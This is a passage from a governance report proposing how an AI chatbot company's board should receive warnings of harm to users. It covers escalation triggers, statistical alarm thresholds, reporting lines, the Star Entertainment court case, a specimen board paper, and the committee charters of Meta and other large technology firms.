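### Four kinds of trigger

The wording below is a proposal for the example company. Parts of it follow rules in medicine and banking, but no law requires a chatbot company to adopt it.

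| Trigger | Wording | Time limit | Recipient | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single grave event | A credible report links the product to a death, or to level 3 harm of a kind the risk committee has not heard about | 24 hours after anyone at the company receives the report | Chair of the risk committee | Nobody |
| Rate crossing a limit | Level 3 cases reach eight in a calendar month, or the running total reaches seven | Two working days after the case that crosses the limit | Whole risk committee | Nobody, but the chair may decide that no meeting is needed |
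| Management decision | Management plans a launch despite a written objection from safety staff about level 3 harm, or declines a fix for such harm for commercial reasons | Five working days before the launch, or two after declining the fix | Whole risk committee | The chair may shorten the notice before a launch, in writing |
| Outside event | A regulator or the police open an inquiry into harm to users, or a lawsuit or lawyer's letter blames the product for a death | 24 hours after it reaches any office of the company | Full board | Nobody, though lawyers may limit the details |

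A single case can matter before any rate changes. Gomez and colleagues point out that the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even one case of smallpox. The closest official model for an individual injury is the US rule on drug trials, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*. A company testing a drug must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction within seven days of first receiving the information, if there is evidence that the drug may have caused it. "Unexpected" broadly means that the trial's documents do not already list the reaction at that severity. This condition keeps the regulator from being flooded with urgent reports of known side effects.

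The proposed trigger applies a similar filter to injuries, but every death counts. A case that repeats a problem management said it had fixed should count as new. The 24-hour limit is shorter than the FDA's because the chair needs only a few sentences at first. Boeing has also used a 24-hour notice. Under the FDA rule, a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm. A notice to directors should include a similar statement about the AI system, because otherwise the company's lawyers may want to wait for proof before sending it.

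The letter about the man with epilepsy would have met this trigger on the day his sister sent it, because he was in intensive care and the committee had never heard of a user stopping epilepsy tablets on the chatbot's advice.

It is harder to decide when a near miss should trigger a notice. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. But a chatbot may give thousands of dangerous answers that nobody follows, and a notice for each would overwhelm the chair, so most near misses belong in the quarterly prevalence figures.

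The trigger for management decisions has a precedent in banking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2023), which supervises national banks in the United States, expects a large bank's risk staff to tell the board or its risk committee about significant cases where they and the chief executive assess a risk differently. Nobody has to show who is right before the staff report the disagreement. OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for these guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion, but the $50 billion threshold still applied in August 2026.

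"Commercial reasons" needs a definition, because a product head can describe almost any refusal as technical. The definition should include cost, growth, a launch date and the fear of annoying users, and the head of safety should decide whether it applies. The trigger should also cover a decision not to warn the police about a user whom reviewers consider dangerous. OpenAI allegedly failed to give such a warning before the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. Gomez and colleagues tested their escalation criteria on that case, which was excluded because AI had not caused the attack.

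Outside events such as lawsuits usually come late, but they still need a trigger because they bring legal deadlines and management cannot prevent them. If the board first learns of a death from a lawsuit, directors should ask why the company had not found the case itself.

### Choosing a limit for the monthly count

The example company received between two and five level 3 complaints a quarter. Suppose it now also counts letters, police requests, lawsuits and flagged conversations, and confirms four level 3 cases in a normal month. It will confirm two in some months and seven in others, even if the product hasn't changed. The committee has to choose a limit that ordinary variation rarely crosses.

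If cases occur independently and at a steady average rate, they follow a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *k* cases in a month that averages four is:

4ᵏ × e⁻⁴ / *k*!

Adding the results for ten and every higher number gives 0.8%, so a limit of ten would produce a false alarm about once every 123 months, or ten years. If the true average doubles to eight, the same calculation with 8 in place of 4 gives a 28% chance of reaching ten in any month. The last column below shows the average number of extra cases, at four a month, that occur before the alarm.

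| Limit | False alarm about every | Chance of catching a doubled rate each month | Average wait | Extra level 3 cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 months | 55% | 1.8 months | 7 |
| 9 | 4 years | 41% | 2.5 months | 10 |
| 10 | 10 years | 28% | 3.5 months | 14 |

Lowering the limit from ten to eight adds about five false alarms a decade, but a doubled rate then triggers the alarm about seven grave cases earlier. Each false alarm means a call for directors and a few days of checking for staff, so eight looks like the better choice. A company whose directors would ignore the sixth false alarm might reasonably prefer nine.

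The risk committee should make this choice. Safety staff can calculate the figures in the table, but the decision requires weighing directors' time against injuries to users, which no formula can do. The head of product should not choose, because an alarm may lead the company to take a feature offline.

High counts are more common than the Poisson formula predicts when cases cluster. A faulty model update can injure several people in the same week, and reviewers who clear a backlog can confirm a month's cases in a day. The first cluster is a real problem that the committee should hear about, while the second is an artefact of the review process.

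A limit set around the normal level also doesn't show whether that level is acceptable. Four level 3 cases a month is 48 a year, and a trigger that only detects increases would alert the board to almost none of them. Gomez and colleagues call continuing harm like this a "standing condition". They recommend alerts for abnormal changes in its rate, severity or distribution, and cite British banking rules that require firms to decide how much disruption is intolerable. The committee should likewise decide each year whether it will tolerate four cases a month, and record its reasons.

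EU rules on technology failures at financial firms use fixed limits instead. Gomez and colleagues list several, including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, and more than 24 hours of disruption. These limits are easy to test, but 10% of the example company's users is a million people. For a chatbot company, the rules' requirement to combine incidents with the same root cause is more useful. If five users stop taking different medicines after similar advice, the company should record one problem with five victims.

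### Catching a slow rise

Unlike a monthly limit, a cumulative count, which statisticians call a CUSUM chart, takes earlier months into account. Each month, the company adds the number of cases to a running total and subtracts five. Five is about halfway between four, the normal monthly number, and six, the higher number this version is designed to detect. If the total would fall below zero, the company sets it to zero. A total of seven triggers an alarm.

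| Month | Level 3 cases | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 |

No month reached eight cases, so neither monthly limit would have triggered. But the company confirmed 38 cases in half a year instead of the usual 24, and the running total passed seven in the sixth month.

If the rate stays at four a month, this chart gives a false alarm about once in nine years, nearly as rarely as a monthly limit of ten. If the rate rises to six a month, the chart detects the increase after seven months on average, while the limit of ten takes twelve. A monthly limit of eight would take only about four months, but would give far more false alarms. A company that already uses a limit of eight can add the running total as a backstop, but it would then get a false alarm about every 17 months at worst, instead of every 20.

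The floor at zero stops earlier good results from offsetting later harm. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated surgery in which 10% of patients normally die. A cumulative chart with this floor flagged a run of six deaths every time. A popular chart that let earlier good results offset later deaths flagged the same run 32% of the time. After investigating an alarm, the company would normally reset the total to zero.

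The best-known case for cumulative counting is that of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a cumulative chart could in theory have flagged the death rate among his patients at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. Most of his known victims died after that date. In practice nobody could have drawn the chart, because death rates for individual doctors were not available.

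Results from the same method also show why an alarm should be investigated before anyone draws conclusions from it. When researchers applied the method to the records of 1,009 doctors from 1993 to 1999, it flagged twelve, including Shipman. The other eleven had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of births, advises investigators to check first that the data are accurate. At the example company, that would mean looking for duplicate reports and cleared backlogs.

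### Why the committee should fix the limits before launch

The committee should approve each limit before the feature goes live, when nobody knows which limit it will cross, and only the committee should be able to change it. After launch, a product head with nine cases can find good reasons to set the limit at ten. The OCC expects something similar of large banks, where the board or its risk committee must approve, at least once a year, the bank's statement of how much risk it will accept.

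A new product has no baseline yet. Gomez and colleagues warn that a meaningful one needs enough recorded events to show a trend, which may take a company many months to collect. Until then, the company could tell the chair about every level 3 case. This would be excessive for an established product but is probably right for one whose dangers nobody knows.

The baseline can also drift upward if the company recalculates it every year from the previous twelve months. After a year at six cases a month, six becomes the baseline, and a limit chosen to give one false alarm in about ten years rises from ten cases to thirteen. The increase is then unlikely to set off a warning, even though nobody decided to accept it.

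If the company grows from 10 million to 15 million users and the risk to each stays the same, it will confirm six cases a month on average, up from four. The committee may then decide to raise the limit, but it should keep the old one until it has voted on the change, because two more people a month are suffering grave harm.

### How triggers fail

People learn to ignore alarms that go off too often. Since 2007, a system at Imperial College London has sent English hospitals alerts about unusually high death rates for particular conditions. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) explains that the system's designers set a strict threshold because frequent false alarms would erode confidence in it. Each condition or procedure tracked at each hospital organisation had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year.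 But the system tracked 122 conditions and procedures at about 135 organisations, so chance alone could produce about 17 alerts a year, up to a fifth of the total.

The example company would face the same problem if it tracked ten separate counts by kind of harm and age group. If the limit on each count gave a false alarm every 20 months, the committee would receive six false alarms a year. It should reserve the tightest limits for level 3 harm and leave most other counts to the quarterly report.

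Some evidence suggests that people treat repeated alerts differently. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports that the hospital regulator pursued 44% of alerts when the same hospital had received one for the same condition within a year, compared with 79% of other alerts. Fatigue may not explain the difference, since some alerts overlapped with inquiries already under way. Hospitals that investigated repeated alerts also reported problems with care in 52% of cases, compared with 75% for single alerts.

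Hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of all the alerts that the regulator pursued, and thought that failings might have affected patients in 25%. It is less certain whether the alerts saved lives. The risk of death fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert, but Cecil and colleagues caution that unusually high figures tend to fall back anyway. A median of 15 weeks passed between a hospital's crossing the threshold and the letter to its chief executive, so a trigger that depends on late data can take as long to reach directors as a quarterly report.

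Managers can delay an alarm by keeping cases "under investigation". Suppose ten level 3 reports arrive in March and reviewers confirm seven by the end of the month. If they confirm the other three in April, a monthly limit of eight doesn't trigger in either month. Under the FDA's rule, the deadline for reporting an unexpected death runs from when the company first receives the information. For other serious reactions, the company has 15 days from when it decides the case qualifies, so it can delay the deadline by deciding slowly.

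The example company should count each case in the month the report arrived. A case still undecided after 14 days should count as confirmed until a reviewer rejects it, and the company should calculate its normal level in the same way. The running total gives some further protection if a manager holds the count at seven every month to stay under the limit of eight. It would rise by two a month and pass its own limit of seven in the fourth month.

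People can also lower a case's severity rating as it passes up through the company. Someone might change the case of the man with epilepsy from level 3 to level 2 because he recovered and left hospital after a week. If the true rate doubles to eight a month but managers downgrade a quarter of the cases, the recorded average is six, and the chance of reaching a limit of eight in a given month falls from 55% to 26%.

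Drug regulation guards against this by counting a reaction as life-threatening if either the doctor running the trial or the company thinks it was, so the company can't lower the classification alone. At the example company, the highest level assigned by any trained reviewer should count towards the trigger. Only a reviewer outside the product team should be able to lower that level, with a written reason, and the committee should see a list of these changes.

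Gomez and colleagues scored cases of psychological harm from chatbots and of sexual deepfakes on a five-level scale. Neither type reached level 4 in any single category, although regulators treated both as severe. A reviewer who applied such a scale as written would keep these cases below the trigger. The company's definition of level 3 should therefore state that a suicide attempt or a psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital counts as a grave injury.

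A trigger can also work as intended and achieve nothing, because it only requires someone to inform the board. Magic, which develops AI for writing code, has a policy that requires its engineers to tell the board immediately when a model passes a set score on a programming test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the policy 25% for its escalation procedures, noting that it listed only one element, informing management and the board. The OCC requires more when a bank breaks a risk limit. The bank must describe in writing how it has resolved or will resolve the breach, and its rules must include consequences that depend on the size and frequency of the breaches.

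Each notice should therefore end with a decision for the directors to make and a default that applies if they don't. After the epilepsy letter, the chair might receive this: "Should the chatbot stop advising users on giving up prescribed medicine until management has shown that a fix works? It will stop in 72 hours unless the committee decides otherwise." The default matters because the product normally keeps running if nobody acts.

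A default that shuts down every conversation about health after one injury can also do harm, because some people get useful help from a chatbot when they can't reach a doctor. The default should cover only the behaviour that caused the injury, and the chatbot should direct those users to a pharmacist or doctor in the meantime.

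## Who reports to the board and what the board paper contains

Even when a trigger requires someone to tell the directors about a death, that person can describe it so vaguely that nobody acts. The writer of a quarterly paper can do the same. An Australian court recently examined how this happened at Star Entertainment, a listed casino company. The case did not involve AI, but the information passed through a chief executive, a general counsel (the company's senior lawyer) and outside consultants, roles that a chatbot company also relies on.

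### What Star's directors received

Star did business with junkets, which bring wealthy gamblers to casinos and often lend them money. Its largest junket, Suncity, accounted for A$5.9 billion of turnover in the 2019 financial year, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). Suncity had its own gaming room at Star's Sydney casino. In May 2018 Star's chief executive, Matthias Bekier, received an email about suspicious cash dealings in that room. The judge, Michael Lee, found in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (2026) that Bekier should have told the board about the email's contents by its July meeting. The only information about Suncity and the room in that meeting's papers was a reference in Bekier's report.

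Paula Martin was both general counsel and company secretary, the officer who organises a board's meetings and papers. In June 2019 she received a report stating that Suncity "clearly involves a number of criminal enterprises", but did not show it to the board. The directors later asked about press allegations against a rival casino that also dealt with Suncity. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Star Decision* reports that Martin removed details about Suncity from her team's draft reply.

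Other warnings reached the directors in a form that was easy to miss. A 235-page pack from December 2017 included a background check on another junket operator, whom Chinese authorities had reportedly detained over alleged money laundering. The covering paper didn't mention the check. In 2018 the accounting firm KPMG found serious gaps in how Star assessed junkets, but the directors received only summaries that left out key findings and listed the actions management had agreed to take. Some papers arrived moments before the day's meetings began.

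Star's directors asked few questions. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* quotes Lee's finding that the minutes showed "little by way of sustained scrutiny", except when one director questioned how the company decided whom to lend to.

In March 2026 Lee found that Bekier and Martin had breached their duty of care and diligence, and dismissed the claims against all seven non-executive directors. Two other executives had already admitted breaches. In June Lee banned Bekier from managing companies for six years and ordered him to pay A$700,000. ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026) reports that Martin was also disqualified and penalised. Both are appealing against the findings.

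The directors won partly because of how the regulator framed its case, and partly because they could rely on management unless something should have made them suspicious. Lee wrote that clearing them did not mean endorsing how the board worked. The Australian duty requires reasonable care, so it is easier to breach than Delaware's oversight duty, which a director breaches only through bad faith. Similar directors would therefore probably escape liability in Delaware too.

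### Five routes to the directors

| Reporting line | Who can soften the message | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The chief executive and every manager below | Other lines that the chief executive cannot edit |
| General counsel | The general counsel, to limit the company's liability | A rule that reports of harm go to the committee unedited |
| Head of safety, direct to a committee | Executives who control the safety team's data, budget or careers | Committee approval of the safety head's dismissal, pay and budget |
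| Internal audit | Executives who influence what the auditors examine | A committee that approves the audit plan and appoints the audit head |
| Outside assessors | Whoever hires them or summarises their work | A committee that hires them and receives the full report |

The chief executive has to be one of these reporting lines, because directors need someone who can answer for the whole company and carry out their decisions. Relying on this line alone is dangerous, because executives may tell directors only what they want to hear, as Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The chief executive should be able to add a response to a paper about harm but not change the paper.

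A general counsel has a professional reason to be careful about putting bad news in writing, since it may become evidence in a lawsuit. Martin argued that she reported only to the chief executive, and that informing the board was his job. Lee rejected this because she owed her duty to the company and had a direct line to the board's chair. Officers of Delaware companies must also report red flags upward. Lee expected Martin to make sure the directors knew what she knew, but not to recommend that Star stop dealing with Suncity. This rule is useful for anyone who reports harm, because they don't need a solution before they speak.

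The head of safety knows most about harm to users and should normally write the board paper. But if the chief executive can dismiss that person, the direct line to the board may fail when directors most need it. The board should therefore have to approve any dismissal, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires for compliance heads at the largest services. It should also approve the safety head's pay and budget, because the chief executive could otherwise take away most of their staff instead of dismissing them. If the safety head resigns, the chair of the committee should privately ask them why.

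The committee should also speak with the safety head, without other executives present, at every regular meeting. If private sessions happen only on request, asking for one implies an accusation. The safety head may still depend on the product team for data, and direct access to the committee doesn't guarantee accurate reporting. At the US bank Wells Fargo, for example, a report to a board committee gave a misleading picture of misconduct by sales staff.

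### What internal audit adds

Internal audit is a team that checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board instead of to the executives whose work it checks. Schuett argues for it using the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. At the example company, the product team would manage the chatbot's risks, the safety team would advise and challenge it, and internal audit would tell the directors how far they could trust both. A chief risk officer might report that prevalence is 0.125%, while the audit head reports that the method behind the figure is flawed.

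The auditors could trace twenty letters that mention a hospital from arrival to the board paper, because a small random sample of complaints would probably miss the most serious ones. They would have found that a support agent had recorded a man's seizure as "bad medical advice".

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of a company's models, its governance, and the systems around the models, such as monitoring and incident response. Model audits cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest, while governance audits are cheaper and stay valid longer. The paper also cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three releases. The example company could therefore audit its reporting lines once a year and recheck its classifier whenever the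 model changes.

Few auditors know how to test a classifier. Gomez and colleagues describe a mixed arrangement in which an in-house audit head hires outside specialists. The audit head knows where the company's records are, but the team may be less independent than an outside firm. Their work concerns catastrophic risks at companies that develop the most powerful models, so applying it to harm to individual users goes beyond its original scope. The EU's voluntary code for such developers already expects them to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

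Schuett also accepts that internal audit slows work down, depends on the skill of the auditors and can come under senior management's control. At Star, for example, Martin was chief legal and risk officer from August 2019 and was responsible for the legal, risk, compliance, internal audit and company secretarial functions, so one executive could block all of these formally separate routes to the board. A company should therefore not put the safety head, the audit head and the general counsel under the same executive, or let any of them do another's job.

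### Assessors and employees

Outside assessors depend less on the company for their careers, but they examine only what they are hired to examine. KPMG found Star's weaknesses, but management's summaries hid them from the directors. Two earlier favourable official reviews had also helped to reassure the board. Outside testing of AI models is limited in scope too. Gomez and colleagues find that it mostly covers particular capabilities and safeguards, with little evidence that anyone independent checks how companies govern themselves. A model can therefore pass these tests even if the company loses letters from its users' families.

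Employees need a route that avoids all these people. Schuett suggests internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers because it is independent of management. At the example company, a message about user-level harm could go to the audit head and the chair of the risk committee at the same time, so neither can suppress it. Many messages will probably be complaints about managers or pay. The audit head can sort them, but the chair should see a list of every message, including those the audit head passed to human resources.

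More reporting lines don't always help. Schuett cites research on "assurance fatigue", in which directors receive so many uncoordinated reports that they lose track of what nobody has checked. For the example company, a quarterly paper from the safety head, an annual audit of the reporting lines and an annual outside review of conversations would probably be enough. The staff channel would always stay open.

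### An audit committee or a safety committee?

Most listed companies already have an audit committee with independent members and access to internal audit. Having it oversee user safety takes little effort and avoids arguments about which committee is responsible. But the committee has to meet legal deadlines for the accounts, so a paper on self-harm could easily be left to the last ten minutes of a meeting about revenue.

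A dedicated safety committee has more time and can recruit people who understand the harm, such as a doctor or someone who has run an online safety team. Boeing chose this approach after the 737 MAX crashes. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) describes a safety committee alongside an audit committee responsible for monitoring legal compliance, and a commitment to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Safety was also a standing item at every full board meeting, which matters because directors outside a safety committee may otherwise leave safety to the committee.

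Whether to create a separate committee depends on the business. The example company sells only a chatbot, so it should have a user safety committee made up of three of its nine directors. One of them should also sit on the audit committee, which would continue to oversee internal audit. A bank that uses a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours hardly needs a new committee. Its audit or risk committee could review the quarterly paper, provided the paper has a fixed place on the agenda and at least one member can question the figures.

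### When another company supplies the model

A deployer that licenses its model from a supplier needs a contract that requires the supplier to report harm at other customers, changes to the model, and the model's known weaknesses. The deadlines below are proposals, not market practice.

| What the supplier must send | Deadline |
|---|---|
| News of any death or level 3 harm linked to the same model at another customer, without names | 24 hours after the supplier learns of it |
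| Notice of changes to the model or its safety filter | 30 days before the change, or the same day for an urgent safety fix |
| The filter's measured error rates | With every new version |
| Relevant weaknesses found by the supplier's own tests or by outside assessors | Ten working days |
| Any records it holds that are needed to investigate a case | Two working days after a request |

The contract should state that a notice is not an admission of fault, as with urgent notices to directors. Confidentiality terms must let the deployer show the notices to its directors and to regulators. The deployer should accept a matching duty to report its own level 3 cases to the supplier, because otherwise the supplier has nothing to pass on.

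Large deployers may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small business usually has to accept the supplier's standard contract. Its directors should see a short list of what the supplier won't disclose. They can then pay for more testing, keep the chatbot away from subjects such as medicine, or choose another supplier. The board paper should name the supplier next to any figure the supplier calculated, since the deployer's staff can't vouch for it.

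### A specimen board paper

The sample paper below covers the quarter in which the sister of the man with epilepsy wrote to the example company. It assumes that reviewers now read every complaint and did so last quarter too. The first page contains the measures.

**Risk committee paper: user safety, quarter to September 30. Author: head of safety**

| Measure | This quarter | Last quarter | Range or comment |
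|---|---|---|---|
| Users given dangerous advice each week | 0.125%, or 12,500 people | 0.125% | 10,700 to 14,200 people |
| Minors given dangerous advice each week | 1.0%, or 5,000 people | 0.5% | 4,700 to 5,200 people |
| Confirmed level 1 cases | 800 | 1,000 | Reviewers read 1,500 complaints, up from 1,440 |
| Confirmed level 2 cases | 80 | 100 | From the same complaints |
| Confirmed level 3 cases | 5 | 2 | At an average of three, chance gives five or more in 18% of quarters |
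| Level 3 cases that outsiders found first | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | Our software found none of them first |
| Time from first signal to fix | 10 days for nine problems | Not measured | A tenth problem has been open for 200 days |
| Repeat harms after a fix | 1 | Not measured | See case B |
| Safety proposals declined | 1 | 0 | See staff dissent |

The second page explains the figures and asks for a decision.

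| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Case A, level 3 | A man with epilepsy asked whether he could stop taking his tablets. The chatbot told him he could. He had a seizure and spent a week in hospital, including time in intensive care. His sister told us. |
| Case B, level 2 | A user lost a year's savings in an investment that the chatbot had wrongly described as insured. Management reported this error fixed in June. |
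| Open fix 1 | The chatbot gave about 400 people a week dangerous advice about prescribed medicine. A user first complained 200 days ago. Since August it has refused to advise anyone on giving up such medicine. Owner of the permanent fix: head of product. Due November 30. |
| Open fix 2 | The rate for minors has doubled and we don't know why. Owner: head of safety. Findings due October 31. |
| Staff dissent | Management wants to lift the August block on December 1 and add a warning to answers. Our medical reviewer disagrees, because the new version told 3 of 200 simulated patients to stop a medicine without seeing a doctor. In July, before the new triggers applied, the head of product declined a similar warning because it might annoy users. |
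| Decision requested | Should the block stay until the head of safety confirms that the new version has passed its medical tests? It will stay unless the committee decides otherwise. |

Under the old system, the directors saw a green line for this quarter. The specimen board paper, based on the same complaints, reports a near-death, a doubled rate among minors and a disagreement that only the board can settle. It also shows that less serious cases fell, so a reader can't accuse the safety head of choosing only bad news.

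An appendix should state the assumptions behind the ranges, which are that the classifier catches exactly 80% of real cases and that reviewers check 400 flags overall and another 400 from minors. It should also describe each of the other four level 3 cases in one or two sentences. Campos and colleagues recommend pairing each measure of risk with a measure of whether the safeguards work, and setting a required level for both. The medical tests measure whether the safeguards work, so the committee should set the pass mark before it sees the results.

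Case descriptions should leave out names, places and exact dates. A director who has read about a lawsuit may still recognise the person, so the paper should also leave out any medical detail that the decision doesn't require. Dissent should appear in the dissenter's own words. If the dissenter fears retaliation, the audit head can confirm that the view is genuine without giving a name.

Nobody appears to have tested this format on a real board. Its main weakness is that the safety head chooses the two cases. Internal audit can check that choice by reading the other confirmed cases once a year and telling the committee if they give a different picture.

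### Long papers and AI summaries

Star's directors argued that they couldn't reasonably be expected to read such long papers in full. Lee rejected this. Mallesons quotes his judgment that directors "cannot rely upon an inability to cope with the volume of information", because they can control how much they receive and when. *AI and board reporting*, by the Australian directors' institute AICD, summarises his view that packs grow because they serve both to inform the board and to protect their authors from criticism. Directors then read what looks central and assume that management would have highlighted anything alarming.

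Many directors now use AI to get through these papers. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that boards mostly use it to summarise papers and tidy minutes, often without a formal policy. In Star's case, which involved no AI, Lee warned against "private reliance" on computer-generated summaries without an agreed policy. He did not object to directors using AI to help them understand the papers, provided that they still read them and use their own judgment.

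A good AI summary of Star's 235-page pack might have included the background check, which was in the pack, but it could not have included the weaknesses that KPMG described, because management had left them out of the summaries it sent. An AI summary can also leave out the most important line. A three-sentence summary of the specimen might well include the true statement that total cases fell by a fifth and omit the man in intensive care.

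The example company's board should therefore limit the user safety paper to the two pages and a short appendix, and refuse papers that arrive less than five days before a meeting unless a trigger has been met. Directors shouldn't need AI to read a paper that short, but they can reasonably use an approved AI tool to search past papers, for example to check whether management has reported fixing the same problem before.

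### Will candour be used in court?

Lawyers may object that a paper like this would help anyone who sues. How serious that risk is depends on who is suing.

Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing usually begin by asking for documents under section 220 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*. They must have a proper purpose, and if that purpose is to investigate misconduct, they need a credible basis for suspecting it. Before 2025, courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over directors' emails too. A March 2025 amendment limited the right mainly to a list of formal records, including board and committee minutes and materials that directors received in connection with board or committee actions.

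The specimen is submitted for a decision, so a shareholder with a proper purpose could probably obtain it. A company might argue that a paper sent only for information is outside the list. To get other records, such as emails, a shareholder must now show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those particular records are essential. But if a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent, which could mean emails. A board's informal messages are therefore better protected if it keeps proper minutes.

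The second Boeing ruling showed that candour does not by itself expose directors to liability in these suits. Debevoise adds that Boeing's records helped the directors because they covered not just the risk but also the diagnosis of each problem, the response and the person responsible. The open fixes in the specimen do the same. Minutes should record which papers the directors received, what they asked, what they decided and who disagreed. None of Star's non-executive directors gave evidence at the trial, so Lee had to rely heavily on the minutes to work out what they had known. Minutes recording only that a paper was "noted" would not have helped a director who had asked a good question about it.

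The objection is stronger when an injured user sues the company. Section 220 doesn't limit what that person's lawyers can demand, and a board paper could show a jury that senior people knew of a danger. But the company would already hold the sister's letter, the conversation and the complaint from 200 days ago, which could all show that it knew. The most damaging fact in the specimen is that the head of product refused a warning because it might annoy users. Leaving that fact out of the board paper would not erase the emails about it, and would deny the directors the chance to reverse the decision before someone else was hurt.

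US federal courts also bar claimants from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. This rule protects the improvement more than the board paper about it, and it doesn't cover improvements made before the claimant was hurt.

Companies sometimes try to keep such papers secret by sending them through a lawyer. Legal privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Two Australian rulings from 2026 show how this can fail. Mondaq's *Medibank Private Limited v McClure*, a briefing on a dispute over post-incident reviews, explains that courts consider what the company was trying to achieve, however it labels the documents. Lee (2026), in *Credit Suisse Virtuoso SICAV-SIF v Insurance Australia Limited (Privilege Hearing)*, refused to protect reports that involved in-house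 lawyers but also served commercial, risk and compliance purposes. US courts also consider a document's purpose, and a quarterly safety paper exists to help directors run a company.

Delaware courts can order a company to show even genuine legal advice to shareholders who have good cause to see it. According to DAC Beachcroft, the Privy Council (the final court of appeal for Bermuda and several other jurisdictions) has rejected a comparable rule that stopped companies from asserting privilege against their shareholders.

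The example company should therefore put advice about the family's possible lawsuit in a separate paper from the general counsel, and write the safety paper as if a judge will read it. The safety head should state what the chatbot told the man and what happened to him, and leave the question of negligence to the lawyers.

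## What AI companies disclose about their boards' oversight

Outsiders almost never see a board paper like the specimen. They have to judge a company's oversight from its committee charters, securities filings and proxy statement, which a listed company sends to shareholders before the annual meeting. These documents name the directors responsible for AI and sometimes set how often they meet, but rarely specify what they must learn about injured users.

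### Meta's rules for privacy and for young users

In June 2025 Meta's board made its audit and privacy committee responsible for generative AI and young users. Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) lists both subjects under "product compliance", alongside cybersecurity. It does not specify what information the committee must receive about either. The committee must review the company's legal compliance programme at least once a year, but that review need not cover bad AI advice that breaks no law.

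The same charter is much more exact about privacy:

| | Privacy | Generative AI and young users |
|---|---|---|
| Regular report | Management briefs the committee every quarter, including on old risks that persist | None specified |
| Outside check | An independent assessor reports every quarter and meets directors without management | None specified |
| Protection for the person in charge | Only a majority of the committee can remove a privacy compliance officer | None specified |
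| Follow-up | Management presents its plans to fix problems after each two-yearly assessment | None specified |

The privacy rules are strict because the Federal Trade Commission's order against Facebook required them to be. Meta could create most of the reporting line proposed for the example company by extending these four rules to user safety.

Meta's directors once had a broader duty. Facebook's *Audit & Risk Oversight Committee Charter* (2018) required them to review, at least once a year, the main ways people could use its services to "facilitate harm or undermine public safety". Shareholders had pressed for similar oversight after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and more than 45% of independent shareholders backed a proposal for a risk committee, according to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2021). The proposal failed, but Open MIC's *Following pressure from shareholders, Facebook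 board adopts new focus on privacy* reports that the board renamed its audit committee and gave it many of the proposed duties. By September 2022, Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee* (2022) no longer included the yearly harm review.

Meta later had a committee with a clearer remit. The *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) made young people's well-being and the development of AI part of the committee's main responsibilities and required it to meet every quarter, but the required quarterly briefing covered only privacy. The 2025 reorganisation moved these subjects to a committee that also oversees the accounts, tax and transactions with insiders. The new charter omits the power, included in the earlier ones, to investigate with full access to the company's records and staff. Delaware law still allows directors to inspect records for purposes related to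 their role.

Meta's *Audit & Risk Oversight Committee Charter* (2024) gave staff a confidential channel only for concerns about accounting and auditing. The 2025 charter extends the channel to breaches of securities law and of the company's code of conduct. An engineer who thinks a lawful product is hurting teenagers would still have to argue that the concern fits one of those categories.

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that the new committee met five times between June and December 2025, and the full board eight times during the year. A separate risk and strategy committee met twice. Its members advise on balancing growth against the company's exposure to risk, but Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) doesn't mention user safety. Senior management identifies the key risks and reports the "most significant" ones to directors, so it filters what they see, as management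 does at the example company.

### Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon

Alphabet agreed in 2025 to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance to settle a derivative suit in which shareholders accused its directors of failing to prevent breaches of competition law. The settlement provides for a board committee devoted to risk and compliance, which the audit committee had handled alongside the accounts. It also creates a committee of senior executives that reports to the chief executive on regulatory problems. Directors should therefore have more time for legal risks. But the suit did not concern injured users, and a report on competition cases would satisfy much of its purpose.

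By 2025, Microsoft's board had assigned responsible AI to its environmental, social and public policy committee. Amazon's nominating and corporate governance committee has overseen human rights, ethical business practices and related risks to customers. These remits are broad enough to cover everyday harm, but they would also allow a committee to hear about principles and staff training all year without learning of a single confirmed case of harm.

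### OpenAI's power to stop a release

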